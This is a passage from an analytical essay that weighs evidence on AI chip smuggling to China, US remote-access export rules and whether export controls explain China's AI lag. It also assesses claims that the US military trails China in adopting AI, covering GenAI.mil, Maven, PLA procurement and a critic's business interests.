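Many controlled chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power in China. The estimate's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on the number and size of sellers on China's gray market. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total depends largely on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter is detected, based on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

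Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The largest criminal case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that reached China.

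The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had located equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation, according to the opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), but nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so chips are in China or that Megaspeed diverted them.

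Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. In written testimony he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone there (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China*, 2026). Meeks was not describing an admission about Megaspeed, so the two statements are compatible. Huang's defense is that Nvidia did not know (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026), but he had previously expressed certainty that no diversion was happening (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, 2026).

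On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in public (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Its chairman, Tim Scott, cited "troubling reports" of diversion, and Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about it. The senators' accusations don't establish that diversion occurred or that Huang lied.

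### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, which the rules generally allowed until November 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centers in Southeast Asia to train models. *The China syndrome* cites research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggesting that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed also sold remote access. This allegation is separate from smuggling because the chips would have stayed outside China.

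BIS announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to US chips on 15 November, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect four days later. Exporters now need a license if they know chips will go to a data center giving Chinese companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,800 points per chip, that is about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

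The new rule still covers exporting the chips but not renting them out remotely. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by the start of December.

### Do the controls explain why China trails?

Supporters of the controls can cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress estimated how selling China the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer Nvidia chip, would affect the American advantage in computing power for 2026. The advantage was 31 times with no exports and less than four times with large ones.

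The license applications are stronger evidence, because they show what companies tried to buy. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Companies then applied to send China 3.4 million more chips within about six months. Some applications may have been duplicates or too optimistic, but Chinese demand clearly far exceeded supply.

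Critics reply that the controls handed the Chinese market to local suppliers and so have "already largely backfired", a phrase quoted by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia had about 90% of that market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. After the H20 restrictions, Huawei overtook it as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. The controls therefore gave Huawei customers, but this doesn't show that they made China stronger. The market in which Huawei has gained share is short of chips, and the equipment controls limit how many Huawei can supply. Beijing set targets for making its own chips as early as 2015, so it would have supported Huawei even without the controls.

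The argument that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient is more convincing. US computing power is about seven times China's. If both countries devoted the same share to their largest training runs, and these grew 4.1 times a year, China would reach a given size of run after

ln 7.2 / ln 4.1 ≈ 1.4 years

or about 17 months. Yet most estimates put its models less than nine months behind. Something is making up the difference. Efficient engineering probably accounts for part of it, and so do distillation and chips rented abroad, neither of which is a Chinese advantage that would survive better enforcement.

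Others attribute the US lead to private investment, and they are right about how it began. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip rule, too soon for the rule to have held back a Chinese rival. Five American companies now own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. But lower revenue cannot fully explain China's chip shortage, because companies there were asking to buy millions more chips.

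The gap between US and Chinese models narrowed from years to months while the controls were tightening, which suggests that the controls did little to slow China. However, Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, legal H20s and smuggled chips during that time, and the gap might have closed completely without the controls. In July 2025 AI Frontiers concluded that the controls had severely hindered Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

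Better evidence could come in 2027. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February that year to obtain licenses under the remote-access rule. If developers that rent computing power abroad then release models more slowly, while those with enough chips at home do not slow down, a shortage of computing power was holding them back. Chinese labs' internal records would also help, especially records of experiments abandoned for lack of chips. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused. If that was true of the advanced chips, bad management was as much to blame as the controls.

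None of this would show what China would have done without the controls. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had been able to buy EUV machines from 2019. That is plausible, but it depends on guesses about how much Beijing would have invested, how well SMIC would have used the machines and how far Western chipmakers would have cut their spending in response.

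## Is the US military behind China's in using AI?

The US military is probably ahead of China's in using AI in combat, and public evidence does not show that it is five years behind in using AI overall. The Pentagon was slow to give its staff modern AI tools, and China may lead in drone swarms. But by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million personnel had used its main AI platform, and US forces had used AI to help find targets in a war with Iran.

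### What "five years behind" could mean

Chaillan never explained how he arrived at his figure of five years. One could measure a military's use of AI by its spending, how quickly it buys AI, how many of its staff use it, which systems it has in service or how it fights. A country could lead on one measure and trail on another, and both militaries keep much of the relevant information secret.

Taken literally, Chaillan's claim was that the Pentagon in February 2025 used AI about as well as China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had in early 2020. That can't be right for chatbot models, his main example, because ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022. He told Jekielek that China was putting models from Baidu, DeepSeek and Alibaba into its military networks at all levels of classification, and using them on "very complex weapon systems". He may have meant that the Pentagon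 would need five years to catch up, which nobody can check until 2030. Or he may have been thinking of older kinds of AI, such as image recognition, where a five-year lead is possible.

Spending figures don't settle which military is ahead. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied PLA contracts from 2020 and judged China's military investment in AI "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". The Pentagon has since asked for much more. Its 2026 budget request was the first with a separate line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion, according to MeriTalk. For 2027 it asked for about $55 billion for autonomous weapons, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. There is no comparable public figure for China. Chaillan would also object that spending is weak evidence, since he thinks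 the Pentagon wastes about 70% of its budget on the wrong things.

### The slow start

Chaillan was right that the Pentagon had been slow. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), both former Pentagon officials, complained in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that successful pilot projects "refuse to scale" and that the department was stuck in experimentation, even where AI had proven results. Radha Plumb had led the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had just moved from the top level of the department into its research arm, so the article was partly a defense of her old office.

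The same article contains a counterexample in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the network plan over which Chaillan resigned. The plan later became Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control and came under the CDAO. According to Plumb and Horowitz, the program then produced a first working version in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later.

Parts of the Pentagon built their own chatbots for everyday office work, including the Air Force Research Laboratory's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. Chaillan told Jekielek that such tools were years behind commercial ones and that the money spent on them had pushed the Pentagon further behind China. The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025 in favor of commercial models, which suggests that the Pentagon had come to agree with him about quality. But Koppelman and Spendley's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*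 reports that NIPRGPT had more than 700,000 users by then, so staff were using AI in large numbers, even if it wasn't the best available.

### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The first model was a version of Google's Gemini. The platform opened only 54 days after the order to build it, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). Its author, Joshua Marcuse, works for Google.

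When the platform launched, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and at least one senior Army official wondered whether it was a cyberattack, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered everyone in the department to log in and start using the platform.

GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users by early February 2026 and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Officials still put the total at 1.7 million in August and September. The number of regular users is more informative. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said about half a million people seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

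Other published figures are hard to reconcile with these. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a weekly figure higher than the total Mazol had given two days earlier. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes all 1.5 million users in June as daily users and dates the 80,000 to the platform's launch. But Mazol gave 80,000 as the number of people using generative AI when the Trump administration took office, almost a year before the launch. By December 2025, NIPRGPT alone had almost nine times that many users. GenAI.mil's early growth therefore came partly from people who already had a chatbot and had three weeks to switch.

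GenAI.mil is mostly for paperwork. Staff have used AI to write the reports that Congress requires, according to Fortune (2026), and by April they had built 100,000 agents to help with their jobs. As of September, the platform ran only on an unclassified network, though Mazol said the Pentagon would extend frontier models to secret and top-secret networks.

The Pentagon gets some new models much sooner than others. Marcuse wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the Pentagon on 19 May 2026, the same day as the public. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon announced in February that it would add ChatGPT, but staff got it only on 31 August, after months of security testing. By then the public had had ChatGPT for almost four years. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, now worries more about computing power, and said in September, "We don't have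 the capacity."

### AI in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is better evidence of whether the US military can fight with AI than a chatbot that drafts reports. Built by the software company Palantir, it searches satellite and drone images and other data for targets that artillery and other weapons could hit, according to Task & Purpose. In the war with Iran, it helped analyze intelligence and suggested targets for airstrikes, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official whom Harper cited in September.

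Chaillan said in 2025 that the Pentagon was "still trying to use it for contracts" and was far from having autonomous weapons, while China was not. Maven only suggests targets, so it isn't evidence against his claim about autonomous weapons. But its use shows that US forces use AI for much more than contracts, including in war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how well its systems would perform in one. It's also unclear how much Maven improved the strikes on Iran, or how often its suggestions were wrong.

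Outsiders are finding it harder to follow the Pentagon's progress. On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Stanley said the military had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The name change did not alter any program. But Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website lists only its two most senior officials and that the Pentagon would not say who runs Maven.

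### What China's military is buying

The most detailed public evidence about the PLA comes from its own purchasing documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), a CSET study, covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid.

The PLA's requests varied widely, including software to find American ships and submarines, tools for making deepfakes, and robot dogs for surveillance. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas cheaply to see what worked.

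This supports Chaillan's complaint about American bureaucracy. The CSET researchers wrote in Foreign Affairs that US defense purchasing had long "moved at a glacial pace", according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. The Pentagon can move as fast as the PLA's deadlines when its leaders push. GenAI.mil is one case, and by the CDAO's own account a project called Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. These are showcase projects, however, whereas the PLA put short deadlines on many routine requests. (Whether its suppliers met them is unknown.)

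The documents don't show that the PLA is ahead. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to working systems, and they found no requests for major weapons. Some of the requests are evidence against a five-year Chinese lead. In 2023 and 2024, the PLA was asking for trial versions of software that helps commanders choose targets, when the US already had Maven. The PLA may have had better systems in secret, but then it's odd that it was openly requesting basic ones.

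The PLA also has weaknesses that Chaillan leaves out. It wants AI to advise commanders partly because it distrusts its own officers' decisions, according to Probasco and colleagues, and China's big defense companies have struggled to develop the technology. The PLA also still seeks advanced chips designed in the US.

Evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models is weaker than Chaillan implied. The CSET study found signs that the PLA draws on Chinese language models. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* reports that Chinese military analysts have claimed DeepSeek's models can already perform many military functions. Neither shows that China has put DeepSeek's models into complex weapons at scale.

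### Drones and the "kill web"

China's best claim to a lead is in drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate and can keep going after losing contact with their operators. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) put the US ahead in military AI overall, but cited a Taiwan-based analyst who thought China may have overtaken it in AI for swarms. Chaillan told Jekielek that he had pushed for a special Pentagon office for swarms in 2018 and that the US had not done "nearly enough" since.

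At a parade in September 2025, China displayed underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade can't show how well the drones and aircraft work. China is also studying the drone war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, but what it can learn is limited because it isn't fighting in the war, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026).

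American officials sound increasingly worried. In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, warned about China's "kill web", a network that combines data from satellites, ships and aircraft so that missiles can find distant targets. He said China had been adding AI to it over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds has access to classified briefings, so his alarm deserves some weight. But he also called the network China's version of one the US had been working on "for a long, long time", which makes it sound like China is catching up quickly rather than that it has been five years ahead.

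The Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, published in December 2025, described China's recent military buildup as "historic", according to *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025). That description covers all of China's armed forces, so it doesn't show whether China leads or lags in AI.

### Are companies still refusing to help?

Chaillan's complaint about Google is out of date. In 2018, after its staff protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which grew into today's Maven system. In 2025, Google became the first supplier of GenAI.mil, which OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also supply. Fudan University, citing Reuters, says Google has also agreed to provide AI for classified work, without any right to veto lawful government operations.

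The main exception is Anthropic, which would sell to the Pentagon but not for every purpose. It had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

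Enforcement of the ban has been inconsistent. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month said they could wait. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel supply chain risk designation made under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

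Chaillan could count Anthropic's limits as the kind of reluctance he had complained about. But the Pentagon ended the relationship, giving up some of the best American models. China's government has more power over its companies, but it also relies on ordinary commercial suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that close to three-quarters of the 338 military AI suppliers it studied reported no state ownership.

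### Did ethics take half the money?

No known public budget figures support Chaillan's claim that AI ethics took "50 to 60%" of the Pentagon's AI funding. The same share of the $13.4 billion requested for 2026 would be $6.7 billion to $8 billion. But he was speaking in 2021 and may have had a much smaller research budget in mind.

A weaker version of his complaint is more plausible. Plumb and Horowitz agreed that concerns about military use of AI had sometimes delayed its adoption, but they thought the military could move quickly and still keep safeguards. The Pentagon has since put less emphasis on ethics. The AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026 leaves out the department's AI ethics principles, according to Defense One (2026). If debates over ethics were a main cause of delay, adoption should now speed up. The launch of GenAI.mil doesn't show this effect, because it came a month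 before the strategy.

### Cyber defenses at "kindergarten level"

In his Financial Times interview, Chaillan also said that cyber defenses in some government departments were at "kindergarten level". During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in two campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. These intrusions support his general warning about American cyber defenses, but they are weaker evidence about the departments he was criticizing, because companies and local utilities run most of the systems that were breached. They also don't show a Chinese lead in AI. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency at the time, said AI could amplify such attacks in future.

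In AI for cyber operations, the US military has had access to a model that China probably can't match yet. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has been using Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix flaws in the military's own systems and to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, including China's. It does so on an "experimental" basis despite the ban. A recently departed official told the New York Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". According to the article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried, China may be only months from having a similar model.

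### What Chaillan stood to gain

When Chaillan made the defense claim in February 2025, he was selling a product meant to address the problem he described. He had founded Ask Sage in 2023 to give government staff access to many companies' AI models through one platform. In the same interview, he urged the Pentagon to stop building its own tools and buy from industry, and he named Ask Sage as one option.

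Ask Sage's success is some evidence against Chaillan. It ran an AI workspace for the Army under a contract worth up to $49 million over five years, and in June 2025 the CDAO awarded it another $10 million to reach more of the Pentagon. By November it had more than 100,000 government users. It also said it had approval to handle top-secret information, so at least some staff could use commercial models on classified networks.

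On 10 November 2025 the defense contractor BigBear.ai agreed to buy Ask Sage for $250 million, and it later named Chaillan its chief technology officer. GenAI.mil opened 29 days after the announcement and offered its users much the same service for free. In February 2026, when the Pentagon said it would add ChatGPT and Grok, Chaillan called the move "stupid, wasteful and moronic". He objected that users had to start again whenever they switched models, which is a reasonable complaint about a product. But the Pentagon was now doing roughly what he had asked for a year earlier by replacing government-built tools with commercial ones, though not with his company's.

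Koppelman and Spendley reported this for Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated investment fund was betting against BigBear.ai's shares, so they had a reason to make the purchase look bad. But the deal and Chaillan's posts were public.

Other sellers of military AI give similar warnings. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China and blamed regulation and bureaucracy, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*. Chaillan began making his complaints before Ask Sage existed, and people with nothing to sell agreed that the Pentagon was slow. But he gave the five-year figure only after he had a product to sell, and he has never shown where it came from.
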